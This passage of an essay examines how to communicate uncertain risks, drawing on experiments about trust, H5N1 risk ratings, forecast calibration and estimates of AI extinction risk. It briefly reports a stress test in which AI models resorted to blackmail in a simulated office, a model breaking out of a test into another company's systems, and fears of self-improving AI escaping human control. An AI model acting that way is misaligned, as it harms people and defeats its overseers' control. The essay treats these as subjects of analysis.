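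In the first of four online experiments, van der Bles and her colleagues gave 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, India's tigers or global temperature. Some readers saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure followed by a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the single figure, 4.31 for the range and 3.51 for the sentence. Trust in the people who wrote the report averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order.

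In the later experiments too, the sentence reduced trust more than the range did, mainly trust in the number. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled all four experiments, the sentence's effect on trust in the source was d = −0.21 and the range's was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. For trust in the number, the effects were −0.55 and −0.15. They then tested the range on the BBC News website, which randomly showed visitors one of three versions of a story about unemployment on 15 October 2019. Of those visitors, 1,531 answered questions about the story. Those who read "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure a little less certain than those who read "3.9%", but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist just as much.

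Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 per cent of those aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding the range, 10 to 34 per cent, lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no clear effect on trust in its producers. Adding a sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in its producers by 0.12 points. The 0.12-point drop was detectable in a sample this large, but it is too small to notice in practice.

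In a second experiment, 2,309 British adults read either the average number of daily deaths in the past week (555) or a forecast for the coming week (591, with a range of 371 to 1,081). They thought the forecast was less certain than the count but no less trustworthy, and neither form of uncertainty changed their opinion of the source. However, Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier COVID-19 experiment in which a range around predicted deaths lowered general trust in scientists. In a sea-level rise experiment reported by Stanford News (2019), adding a best and a worst case to the most likely estimate instead raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points.

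One reason ranges reduce trust so little may be that readers don't take much notice of them. In the British COVID-19 experiment, people who saw a range rated the number no more uncertain than people who saw the number alone. In the earlier experiments readers did notice the range, but a sentence saying the figure might be off made it seem about twice as uncertain, and how uncertain a number seemed accounted statistically for how much trust it lost. The words "estimated" and "around" didn't reduce trust at all, and readers apparently didn't notice those either. So ranges preserve more trust than sentences partly because they convey less doubt. They may also help because an official who can say how far off the estimate might be seems to know more than one who says only that it might be off.

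In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) found in two trials that some readers get little from a margin of error. They analysed answers from 452 Norwegians and 543 Americans who had read a summary of a real study on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. The correct reading of the margin of error was that glasses might reduce the risk a little but might also increase it a little. About 27 per cent of the people who saw the margin chose that answer, compared with 2 per cent of those who didn't.

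Plain words about the strength of the evidence worked better for that purpose. In the United States, they raised from 21 to 37 per cent the share of people who understood how unsure the researchers were. But when the summary contained both the plain words and the margin, readers often thought the evidence was weaker than it was. In Norway, adding the margin to a verbal statement of doubt also made the summary seem less trustworthy.

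### Saying that nobody knows yet

Early in an outbreak there is often no estimate to put a range around. Southwell, Sheff and colleagues (2026), in *Acknowledging Uncertainty and the Scientific Process Increases Perceived Trustworthiness*, tested what to say then. In August 2024, 4,040 American survey participants each read one of four messages about a hypothetical outbreak of food poisoning. The best message did four things beyond reporting the situation:

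- It gave a reason for the uncertainty.
- It assured readers that uncertainty is normal in such circumstances.
- It told them when new information would come.
- It committed the agency to an update.

People who read the message found it significantly more trustworthy and scored highest on a measure of assurance and understanding. With about a thousand people per message, though, a difference of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation would be statistically significant, so the gain in trust may be small. Because the message combined all four elements, the experiment can't show whether the reason, the normalising or the promise produced these results.

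Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment, published by Paul Han and his colleagues in 2018, in which admitting uncertainty reduced trust. People in Spain read a statement, attributed to the director of the health ministry, about a hypothetical outbreak of H7N3 flu and a vaccine against it. One version used certain language, another used uncertain language, and a third used uncertain language and added that we never have perfect knowledge of health risks. People trusted the ministry less in both uncertain versions, so presenting the uncertainty as normal didn't prevent the loss of trust.

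The wording probably explains some of the gap between the two results. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, pointed out that the vaccine statements in this kind of study were entirely verbal and highly uncertain, such as not being sure how effective the vaccine would be. Southwell's best message acknowledged uncertainty alongside things the agency did know, including when it would next report. Han's comparison was also the harder test, because the rival message claimed certainty, whereas Southwell's plainer messages gave only the facts of the situation.

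A German study of long COVID supports the idea that the strength of a hedge matters. In it, one scientist gave an estimate of 13 per cent and then called the result "of limited significance". Readers trusted this scientist less than one who gave the figure without comment, although they rated the two equally honest, well-meaning and competent. Gretton and Mastroianni suspect that the hedge was too strong. When a speaker gives a number and then disowns it, people wonder why they needed to hear it. Informal wording may matter too. In another experiment they cite, "sort of" hurt a communicator and "may" did not, though only among readers with weaker scientific reasoning.

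Telling people that uncertainty is normal may still help in other ways. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Han, Scharnetzki and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on ambiguity aversion, a set of reactions to uncertainty that includes perceiving more risk, feeling distress and putting off decisions. According to a summary by The Communication Initiative, presenting uncertainty as expected eased some of these reactions, while messages of hope did not. However, the experiment varied how much uncertainty there was and involved no official whose credibility was at stake.

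When asked directly, people tend to say they like candour. In focus groups that the de Beaumont Foundation, an American public health charity, ran with the CDC Foundation, many participants said they were more likely to trust professionals who admitted what they didn't know. In a survey of German residents, *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications*, a majority of respondents preferred open statements of uncertainty about COVID-19. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who praise openness in general may not trust a particular message more for being open. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues (2024) asked 763 vaccine-hesitant Germans to rank four messages by trustworthiness. A message giving the vaccine's benefits and harms in full came first for 28 per cent, and one giving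 only a favourable percentage came first for 29 per cent.

### After the facts change

So far, the case for admitting doubt is mostly that it does little harm. The argument that it helps depends on what happens when the first statement turns out to be wrong.

In November 2020, before most people had heard how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked, Batteux and her colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half heard the representative "confirm" that it was 60 per cent effective and would significantly reduce infections. The others heard that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and that there might be things nobody knew yet. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put its effectiveness closer to 40 per cent.

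Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative almost equally (d = 0.01), although the researchers had predicted that the uncertain announcement would lower trust at first. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident version, leaving a gap of d = 0.34. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further. The candid representative was wrong too, since 40 per cent lies outside the stated range of 50 to 70. Batteux and colleagues had varied several things at once, including how firmly the representative promised an end to restrictions, so the difference in trust can't be attributed to the range alone. The admission that there might be unknowns may have mattered more, because it was the only part of the statement that covered what happened.

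Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, found a similar protective effect in an experiment with 800 people. A fictitious health authority announced that a new vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle, and either did or did not mention uncertainty. When the evidence changed, the authority kept more of its readers' trust if it had mentioned uncertainty. Gretton and Mastroianni, who reviewed this experiment alongside Batteux's, also found that mentioning uncertainty did not reduce trust at first and somewhat limited the loss afterwards.

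The largest of the two-stage experiments had a more modest result. On 22 December 2020, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns gave 2,165 British residents a manufacturer's estimate of a hypothetical vaccine's safety or effectiveness (*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*). The estimate came alone, with a range, or with a range and an explanation of why nobody could be exact. A few questions later, participants learned that the vaccine had performed at the bad end of the range.

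At the first stage, the range did not reduce people's willingness to have the vaccine. The only negative effect was among people who also got the explanation, who rated the vaccine's safety 0.16 points out of six lower, perhaps because the explanation mentioned side effects that might appear later. At the second stage, people who had seen a range for effectiveness were more willing to be vaccinated than people who had seen only the single figure. The difference was similar for safety but could have been due to chance. In both cases, seeing a range did little to protect people's opinions of the vaccine itself. One reason may be that the bad news on safety was slight. Serious side effects rose from 2 to 6 in 10,000, and 36 per cent of people who had seen only the first figure said this was about what they had expected.

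Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns call early candour an insurance policy. People who expect a result to fall anywhere in a range are less surprised when it falls at the bottom, so they have less to revise. This fits the study's finding that people who had seen the range more often described the update as expected. But the researchers measured opinions of the vaccine, not of the people promoting it, so the evidence that candour protects a speaker comes mainly from the two smaller experiments.

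The complaints of Wegwarth's vaccine-hesitant Germans are what Batteux's experiment would lead us to expect. About a third said that official communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines. Most of that group had found it incomprehensible, and when they ranked their reasons, 37 per cent put first the mismatch between what politicians and scientists had claimed and what then happened. Another 35 per cent chose the gap between the promised 90 per cent effectiveness and all the vaccinated people they saw getting infected. These people already doubted the vaccines and were explaining themselves two years later, and some may have chosen a reason after they had made up their minds.

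### Who is listening, and who is speaking

Prior belief explains some of the variation that wording and timing do not. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, first asked 600 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Each then read that the vaccines either were or were not linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face. Some versions also said that the finding was uncertain and why. Admitting uncertainty lowered people's trust in the information and its source when the evidence agreed with their beliefs, and raised it when the evidence contradicted them. A second experiment, with 1,001 people and evidence on extreme weather, showed the same pattern.

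Both reactions make sense if doubt moves a finding towards the middle. To someone who is sure vaccines are safe, "no link, but we can't be certain" is slightly less welcome than "no link", while to a sceptic it is a less unreasonable version of a claim they reject. The averages may come out near zero because one group's gain in trust cancels the other's loss. However, van der Bles and her colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their experiment on migration figures and found that people for and against immigration reacted to doubt in the same way. Dries and her colleagues suggest that the figures in those experiments weren't controversial enough to produce the effect.

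Admitting uncertainty can also affect one person's trust in two opposite ways that cancel out. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* cites earlier work in which admitting uncertainty made a source seem more honest and, to some people, less competent. A reader who forms both impressions may give the same overall rating as before. Which impression is stronger could depend on how much uncertainty the reader tolerates. Strydhorst and Landrum (2026), in *Too sure or not sure enough*, suggest that trust may depend on whether scientists' doubt matches what a knowledgeable audience will tolerate.

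The effect on trust may also depend on the speaker's reputation. In one experiment that Gretton and Mastroianni describe, people read about the side effects of an acne drug and found the messenger less credible when the risk was given as a range. If the range was fairly narrow, a local doctor lost no credibility but a pharmaceutical company did. This is a single study of a minor illness, but it suggests that readers may see a range as careful when it comes from a doctor and evasive when it comes from a company. A company that sells AI is in the same position as the pharmaceutical company.

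### Doubt that may last for years

The most useful finding for people who warn about AI is that they can probably admit uncertainty without immediately losing credibility. This might hold even for ranges as wide as theirs. In one of the unemployment experiments, the stated fall in unemployment ranged from 17,000 to 215,000, a more than twelvefold difference, and readers who saw this range with the central estimate trusted the number about as much as readers who saw only the estimate. But official statisticians had calculated that range from survey data, and there is no equivalent method for calculating a range for the chance of extinction. The forecasts in the COVID-19 experiment were also for one week ahead, whereas Hubinger's is for ten years ahead.

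When he said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, he was admitting a plain knowledge gap, and the experiments suggest how to state one better. Following Southwell's best message, he would have explained why there is no plan and said when the company would next report on its progress. Although nobody can promise when there will be an answer, a company can set a date for an update and keep to it even if little has changed.

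It is much less clear how several years of such updates would affect trust. In October 2025 Gretton and Mastroianni knew of no research on whether repeated statements of uncertainty affect trust over time, and they thought such research would be valuable because uncertainty often takes time to resolve. In an experiment by Gretton and others, reminding people of changes to COVID-19 advice did less damage to trust if they had been told in advance that guidance changes as science progresses, so an audience might get used to repeated uncertainty. It might equally conclude that the experts will never know. In the two-stage experiments, the benefits all appeared when new evidence arrived, but someone who warns about superintelligence may have to keep admitting uncertainty without reaching that second stage.

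In Batteux's and Stedtnitz's experiments, a vaccine turned out worse than people had been led to expect. A warning about AI might instead be followed by ten uneventful years, and people would then complain that the experts had frightened everyone for nothing. Admitting uncertainty could plausibly protect experts from that complaint too, but these experiments did not test it.

One experiment, reported in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, had people take advice from an artificial agent that either did or didn't attach a measure of uncertainty. They trusted both versions equally at first. After the advice proved wrong, they lost less trust in the version that had shown its uncertainty, and they still trusted it more at the last measurement. This matches the vaccine results. But the participants were judging an adviser they had just worked with, while a member of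 the public who reads a warning is judging people at a company.

Expressing doubt can also limit how far a message spreads. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, analysed more than two million social media posts and found that scientific findings spread less when the wording was uncertain. A careful warning may therefore reach fewer people than a blunt one, even if both are equally credible, and someone else can then give the blunt warning instead.

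People with something to sell can also exploit scientific doubt. In Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), the interviewer asked Dries whether too much openness could feed scepticism. She called it a real danger and cited work by the historian Naomi Oreskes and her colleagues on how various parties used scientific uncertainty to spread distrust in debates such as the one over climate change. She concluded that scientists should still say what they don't know and why. An AI company that opposed regulation could leave out the why and tell legislators that nobody knows enough to act. Readers can check whether the company explains its uncertainty, since an explanation would also show legislators what research would reduce it.

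## How should the size of an uncertain danger be stated?

An official who has admitted what nobody knows still has to tell people how big the danger might be. American officials have mostly described the risk from H5N1 bird flu as "low". The CDC's *A(H5) Bird Flu* (2024), a web page that the agency keeps up to date, still gave that rating for the current public health risk on 20 November 2026. Three days later, the CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) reported four more infections, one of them fatal, and did not change the rating.

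The latest full count is in the ECDC's update of 1 December, which appears in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). Between April 2024 and late November 2026, 76 people in 13 American states had confirmed or reported infections, and three died. Forty-six of them had been around dairy cattle, 24 had worked with infected poultry, and three had been around other animals. Investigators could not trace the other three infections to any animal. They have found no case in the United States of one person infecting another.

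### Three questions behind one word

People who hear that the risk from H5N1 is low may be wondering how likely the virus is to harm them now (present risk), how likely it is to become able to spread between people (emergence), or how much harm it would do if it did (impact). Present risk is tiny for most people. People outside farming worry about H5N1 because of emergence and impact.

Seventy-six known infections among some 340 million Americans in 32 months is about one for every 4.5 million people. The true number is higher, because mild cases go unnoticed. The CDC's *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2025) cites blood tests that found signs of past infection in 7 per cent of dairy workers tested in Michigan and Colorado. It rated the risk to the general population as low and the risk to people in contact with infected animals as moderate to high.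 Calling the risk "low" without saying for whom would therefore mislead someone who milks cows on an infected farm.

The CDC reached "low" by combining a "very low" likelihood of infection with a "moderate" impact, which included higher egg prices and food recalls as well as illness. This impact rating covers the present outbreak, which is mostly among animals. The agency discussed a pandemic under a separate heading, "Future Risk", and gave it no rating, because nobody can predict the changes that would let the virus spread between people. Such changes could occur if H5N1 and seasonal flu infected the same person or animal and swapped genes. Experts were therefore warning about the two viruses circulating together when Gray (2026) reported on the latest farm outbreaks in *Bird flu outbreak raises pandemic concerns as virus spreads across US farms*.

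About half of the cases in WHO's *Cumulative number of confirmed human cases for avian influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) were fatal, compared with three of the 76 cases in the United States. If the virus changed enough to spread between people, its fatality rate might differ from both.

The CDC's sentence is true, but it is limited by the word "current", which is easy to miss. A listener who misses it hears that a pandemic is unlikely, which the CDC has not claimed. Hubinger's phrase "present models" has the same weakness.

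The ratings also vary between agencies. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026), issued after the death in Washington State, rates the risk of infection for people exposed at work as "low to moderate", while the CDC's rating for much the same people is "moderate to high". The two agencies may not disagree, since the CDC also considers how severe an infection would be and WHO rated only the chance of infection, but a farm worker who read both ratings would have no way of knowing that.

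### How the CDC scores emergence and impact

The CDC has a tool for rating emergence and impact separately, the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT), which it built to help officials decide which animal flu viruses to prepare for. In June 2024, experts from the CDC and five other federal bodies used it on the strain from a Texas farm worker. The CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT) Virus Report* (2024) shows their calculations.

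Experts scored ten features of the virus from 1 to 10, each scoring between one and five features in their own field. The CDC averaged the scores for each feature, multiplied each average by a fixed weight and added up the results, using one set of weights for emergence and another for impact. Human infections so far count most towards emergence, followed by how well the virus spreads between laboratory animals. The severity of the disease counts most towards impact. Population immunity averaged 9.14, a bad score, because almost nobody has antibodies to the virus. It adds 1.00 to the emergence score (weight 0.1096) and 1.76 to the impact score (weight 0.1929). The totals were 5.79 for emergence and 6.12 for impact, both in the "moderate" band, which runs from 4.0 to 7.9.

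The scores allow viruses to be compared, but they are not probabilities, so 5.79 does not mean a 58 per cent chance of a pandemic. The CDC states that the tool neither measures the immediate risk to the public nor predicts pandemics. When the CDC compared the Texas strain with fifteen other viruses, it ranked sixth for emergence and seventh for impact. Earlier H5N1 strains of the same family had scored 4.4 for emergence in March 2022, according to *CDC Adds Zoonotic Avian A/H5N1 Clade 2.3.4.4b To IRAT List*, and 5.13 in 2023. The rise in 2024 partly reflects experiments in which the Texas strain spread through the air between ferrets in four cases out of six, which its relatives had not done to any significant extent. Someone who heard only "moderate" for pandemic potential and "low" for present risk would have noticed no change in those two years. The rise then stopped, with two newer strains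 scoring slightly below the Texas strain in the CDC's next round (Avian Flu Diary, 2025).

The ranking of the ten weights is more reliable than their exact values. The weights match a standard formula for turning a ranking into numbers. The largest, 0.2929, is the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, divided by ten, and each smaller weight leaves out one more term from the front. So the judgement behind the weights seems to have been an order of importance, with the formula supplying the decimals. The experts' confidence in the data averaged 2.26, with individual ratings from 0 to 4. A different method can also give a different verbal rating. Jones and Beitelshees (2026), in *Trait-based ViTAP assessment of pandemic potential for US avian influenza A (H5N1)*, scored eleven traits and arrived at 3.28 out of 5, which they called moderate to high. Most of their uncertainty lay in the traits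 that govern transmission.

### What the public understood

In August 2024 a team led by the City University of New York surveyed 10,000 Americans, half of them from rural areas. *Public ignorance, apathy toward avian flu could threaten containment, researchers say*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that only 26 per cent knew that people can catch H5N1. Yet 62 per cent agreed that it is a threat to human health, so at least 36 per cent must have called it a threat without knowing that it infects people. Some may have been thinking of the food supply, and others may have judged it by its name.

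Twenty-seven per cent of respondents thought they were at risk of infection. That is far too many if they meant their present risk, but too few if they meant their risk in a pandemic, because hardly anyone is immune and nearly everyone would be exposed. Neither the survey item nor the CDC's rating made clear which risk it meant.

In *Public Risk Perceptions and Policy Attitudes Toward Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza*, Motta, Lunz Trujillo and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of 831 adults about their worries and about measures to limit the spread of the virus. Few were highly concerned, and less concerned people supported the measures less. Motta and colleagues fear that politicians will not act without a strong signal from the public. Unworried respondents may have judged the present risk correctly, but much of the case for acting early rests on emergence and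 impact. Party and distrust of experts were also associated with lower support, so raising concern might not increase support much. Neither team tested the CDC's wording, and many respondents may never have come across it.

On 13 April 2021 American agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare blood clot in the brain, which the CDC's web page described as "a small number of reports". Within ten days of the pause, Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, showed the CDC's information to two groups of unvaccinated adults and asked them to guess how many reports there had been. In a group of 271 who were neutral or negative about COVID-19 vaccines, 69 per cent guessed 100 or more. In a second group of 286, chosen regardless of attitude, 47 per cent did. Many guesses were wrong by several orders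 of magnitude, though about 85 per cent of each group had rated the text clear and easy to read.

The participants' reading of "small" was reasonable, because a few hundred cases is a small number among the millions of people who had received the vaccine. The phrase seemed precise only to the writer, who knew the number was six. Mishra and Dexter recommend giving figures alongside such words. They did not show the figure to a third group, so the study shows how loosely people read the words but not how much the number would have calmed them. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, not a cross-section of the country.

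### Calibration

People also need a reason to believe a number. Anyone with the records can check a count such as "six", but "a 10 per cent chance" is a forecast, and a forecaster's calibration can be judged only over many forecasts. For example, an agency's calibration could be judged from 100 forecasts made over several years, each about whether a particular outbreak will reach a second country within a month.

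| Stated chance | Number of forecasts | Events expected | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 6 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 7 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 6 |

The agency's 10 per cent forecasts are well calibrated, since chance could easily produce six events instead of the expected five. Its 90 per cent forecasts are overconfident. If each event really had a 90 per cent chance of happening, six or fewer would happen in only about one in 80 sets of ten forecasts. Listeners who knew this record could trust the agency's "10 per cent" and mark down its "90 per cent".

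Skilled forecasting requires more than calibration. An agency that knew only that 27 in 100 outbreaks spread abroad could forecast a 27 per cent chance of spread for every outbreak and be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts would not help anyone tell a dangerous outbreak from a harmless one.

A table testing Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent would have a single row with one forecast. The expected number of events would be a tenth, and the actual number could only be none or one. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, so everyone alive in 2036 will see a zero, whether the chance was 1 per cent or 50. Even without that problem, a decade without extinction would be weak evidence, just as one contained outbreak is. Someone who began by thinking 1 per cent and 10 per cent per decade equally plausible would have to see about 24 such decades in a row before the lower figure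 became ten times as likely as the higher.

### Nearer events that can be scored

Forecasters can be tested on things that happen sooner. In late 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the top quarter of the panel put the chance at 81 per cent and the bottom quarter at 30 per cent. Within a year, OpenAI had published a solution that its AI agents found to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science (September 2026) reported in "Why would you ruin your career?". Such forecasts are commonly scored by squaring the gap between the stated chance and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens. The top quarter's forecast scores 0.04 and the bottom quarter's 0.49, where lower is better.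 One question proves little about forecasting skill, because someone who said 100 per cent without good reason would have scored better than both groups, but results on fifty questions would prove a good deal.

For a warning about AI, the useful questions concern steps on the way to the feared outcome. In 2025, someone could have estimated the chance that a model would break out of a test and into another company's systems within a year, and events in the summer of 2026 would have settled the question. Someone could now estimate the chance that AI systems will run most of a lab's research by a given date. The CDC's H5N1 assessment similarly lists observations that would change its rating, including spread between people outside a household, more cases with no link to animals, and sustained spread in a new species that lives close to people, such as pigs.

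A forecaster's record on nearer events is an imperfect test of their forecast of human extinction from AI. They might predict every advance in AI correctly and still be wrong about extinction, because no earlier event tests whether a superintelligence would turn on people. A good record shows that a forecaster understands how fast the technology is moving. A bad record is more informative, because someone who has repeatedly expected advances too soon has probably predicted extinction too soon as well.

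### Reading "more than 10 per cent"

Hubinger's figure covers ten years. If the danger were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over a decade would mean about 1 per cent a year, since a 99 per cent chance of getting through each year gives a roughly 90 per cent chance of getting through all ten. On that assumption, the chance by the end of 2030, the date people took from Coxon's post, would be a little over 4 per cent. But Hubinger thinks that present models pose little risk, so he can't believe that the danger is constant. If there were no danger for the first five years, the chance would have to be about 2 per cent a year for the next five, and the chance by the end of 2030 would be zero. His agreement with Coxon therefore doesn't show how likely he thinks the danger is by then. "More than" also gives only a minimum, so his estimate could be 11 per cent or 60 per cent.

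The best-known estimates from AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. One question asked for the probability that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who received this version of the question gave a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers, so "the average researcher" can mean either figure. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists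 still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. More than half of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or similar disempowerment, so the median was 10 per cent or higher. This figure comes from the blogger Alexander (2026), whose essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* cites it to show that researchers without company ties are worried too. Some of the apparent doubling since 2023 may come from comparing different questions. AI Impacts asks about extinction in four wordings, and its *FAQ* explains that one of them already had a median of 10 per cent in 2023. Alexander quotes only the description of the outcome, which more than one wording shares, so the essay doesn't show which wording produced the 2024 figure.

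| Whose figure | Outcome | Time limit | Assumption | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None stated | More than 10% |
| Researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Researchers, 2023 | The same | 100 years | None | Median 5% |
| Researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | None | AI outperforms people at every task | 38% gave at least 10% |
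| Researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | None given | Over half gave at least 10% |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | The same | None | Companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median between 40% and 60% |

Newspapers set Hubinger's one in ten beside the 5 and 10 per cent from an earlier AI Impacts poll, which made him look typical. Much of that similarity disappears when the different time limits are taken into account. A 5 per cent chance spread evenly over a century is about 0.05 per cent a year, a twentieth of the yearly risk that his figure implies. His outcome is also narrower than the poll's, which includes humanity surviving but losing control of its future. On the other hand, he answered in September 2026 and the poll's respondents in 2023, and AI advanced enormously in between.

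Assumptions also change the answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the 38 per cent in the table assumes that AI able to outperform people at every task already exists. When Kestin and Soares polled the audience at a Harvard talk on AI extinction, they added the assumption that companies would continue largely unimpeded. The median answer before the talk began was in the 40 to 60 per cent band. Much of the gap between the audience and the researchers must come from who chooses to attend such a talk.

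The researchers' results also depend on who answers. In a discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as unworried ones, the 40 per cent of respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance would represent only about 20 per cent of the whole field. That would still be a remarkable share of a profession.

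LEAP's forecasts show how such numbers can be misreported. Its experts estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the first version of the report gave this as a 23 per cent chance of the scenario, and the organisers corrected it after a critic pointed out the difference. The two would be the same only if the panel were sure to be unanimous. An expert certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who saw a 23 per cent chance of everyone choosing it. Wladawsky-Berger's summary had already repeated the error before it was corrected.

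### When "could" becomes a date

Coxon's post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), used the word "could". Within two days, The Korea Daily ran a headline, *AI extinction risk* (2026), in which researchers warned that "Humanity Faces Doom". Tom's Hardware's headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, kept both the probability and "could", so a reader might take it to mean a 10 per cent chance of a possibility.

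"Could" is a weak claim because it is true of anything with a chance above zero, and Coxon gave no number to go with it. But it does present the outcome as one of several, whereas a date given without it sounds like a scheduled event. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026), a physicist's essay for journal editors, lists what a deadline has to assume: dangerous abilities arrive by the date, someone deploys the systems, safeguards fail, and the result is extinction rather than a lesser disaster. Each step needs its own argument. Multiplying guessed probabilities for the steps can also mislead, because the uncertainties may be linked. For instance, a lab careless enough to deploy a dangerous system early probably has weak safeguards too.

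Turning a probability into a date also changes what counts as failure. If people hear "by 2030" and nothing happens, the forecaster was wrong, whereas with "a 10 per cent chance within ten years", nothing happening is the likely outcome.

### The same three questions for AI

Hubinger says present models pose a low risk, but he worries that people will lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. The H5N1 questions can be applied to that danger. Emergence is the chance that labs build systems able to improve themselves beyond human control, and impact is the chance that such systems then kill everyone. His 10 per cent is the product of the two, and many pairs of numbers give that product. Labs might be almost certain to build such systems, with a one in ten chance that the systems kill everyone. Or the chance of building them might be one in eight, with an 80 per cent chance that they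 kill everyone if built. Someone who believed the first pair would put money into making the systems safe, while someone who believed the second would try to stop anyone building them. A legislator can't choose between these policies from the 10 per cent alone.

Splitting the number also shows where evidence exists. For H5N1, virologists have ferret experiments, lists of worrying mutations and fifteen other viruses for comparison. The closest equivalent to a ferret experiment in AI is a stress test such as the one Anthropic reported in 2025, in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail in a simulated office. Davila Montenegro points out that the scenarios deliberately limited the harmless options. Such a test can reveal a dangerous mechanism without showing how often it would operate outside the laboratory, just as experiments on ferrets in neighbouring cages don't show how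 a virus would spread through a city. AI researchers can measure some factors relevant to emergence, such as the length of task a model can complete, but for impact they have arguments and no actual cases.

### Numbers or words

Davila Montenegro's objection to stating a date also applies to a percentage, because a precise figure can't make the evidence more precise. Gold's complaint about Hubinger was similar. A number looks like a measurement, and people repeat it without the time limit or assumption that gave it meaning, as they did with LEAP's 23 per cent. The CDC seems to share this worry, since it scores viruses on its own scale and declines to convert the scores into probabilities. Davila Montenegro thinks a credible mechanism of severe harm can justify precaution before anyone has a precise probability. Many researchers already want precaution. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound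 alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

When a warning leaves out numbers, people supply their own, as the readers of "a small number of reports" did. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano told the public of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader might take "meaningful" as 2 per cent and another as 40, and they could argue about the warning without realising that they agreed about the size of the risk. Researchers' adjectives are no more consistent. Kestin and Soares labelled the band from 5 to 20 per cent "unlikely" on their questionnaire, so Hubinger could properly have described his estimate to the public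 as unlikely.

On balance, rough numbers seem better than words alone, provided their time frame and assumptions are stated. Replacing a known count, such as 76 infections, with an adjective has no benefit. When the size of the danger is a matter of judgement, "my guess is somewhere between 5 and 30 per cent, within ten years, if companies carry on as they are" implies no more precision than "meaningful risk" and gives listeners a specific estimate to disagree with.

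## Do repeated warnings wear people out?

When officials warn of dangers that each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, about nine in ten of those dangers won't happen. Officials fear that after enough such warnings people will stop listening. People could respond less because they have heard many warnings, whether or not the dangers occurred (alarm fatigue), or because the earlier dangers didn't occur (the cry-wolf effect).

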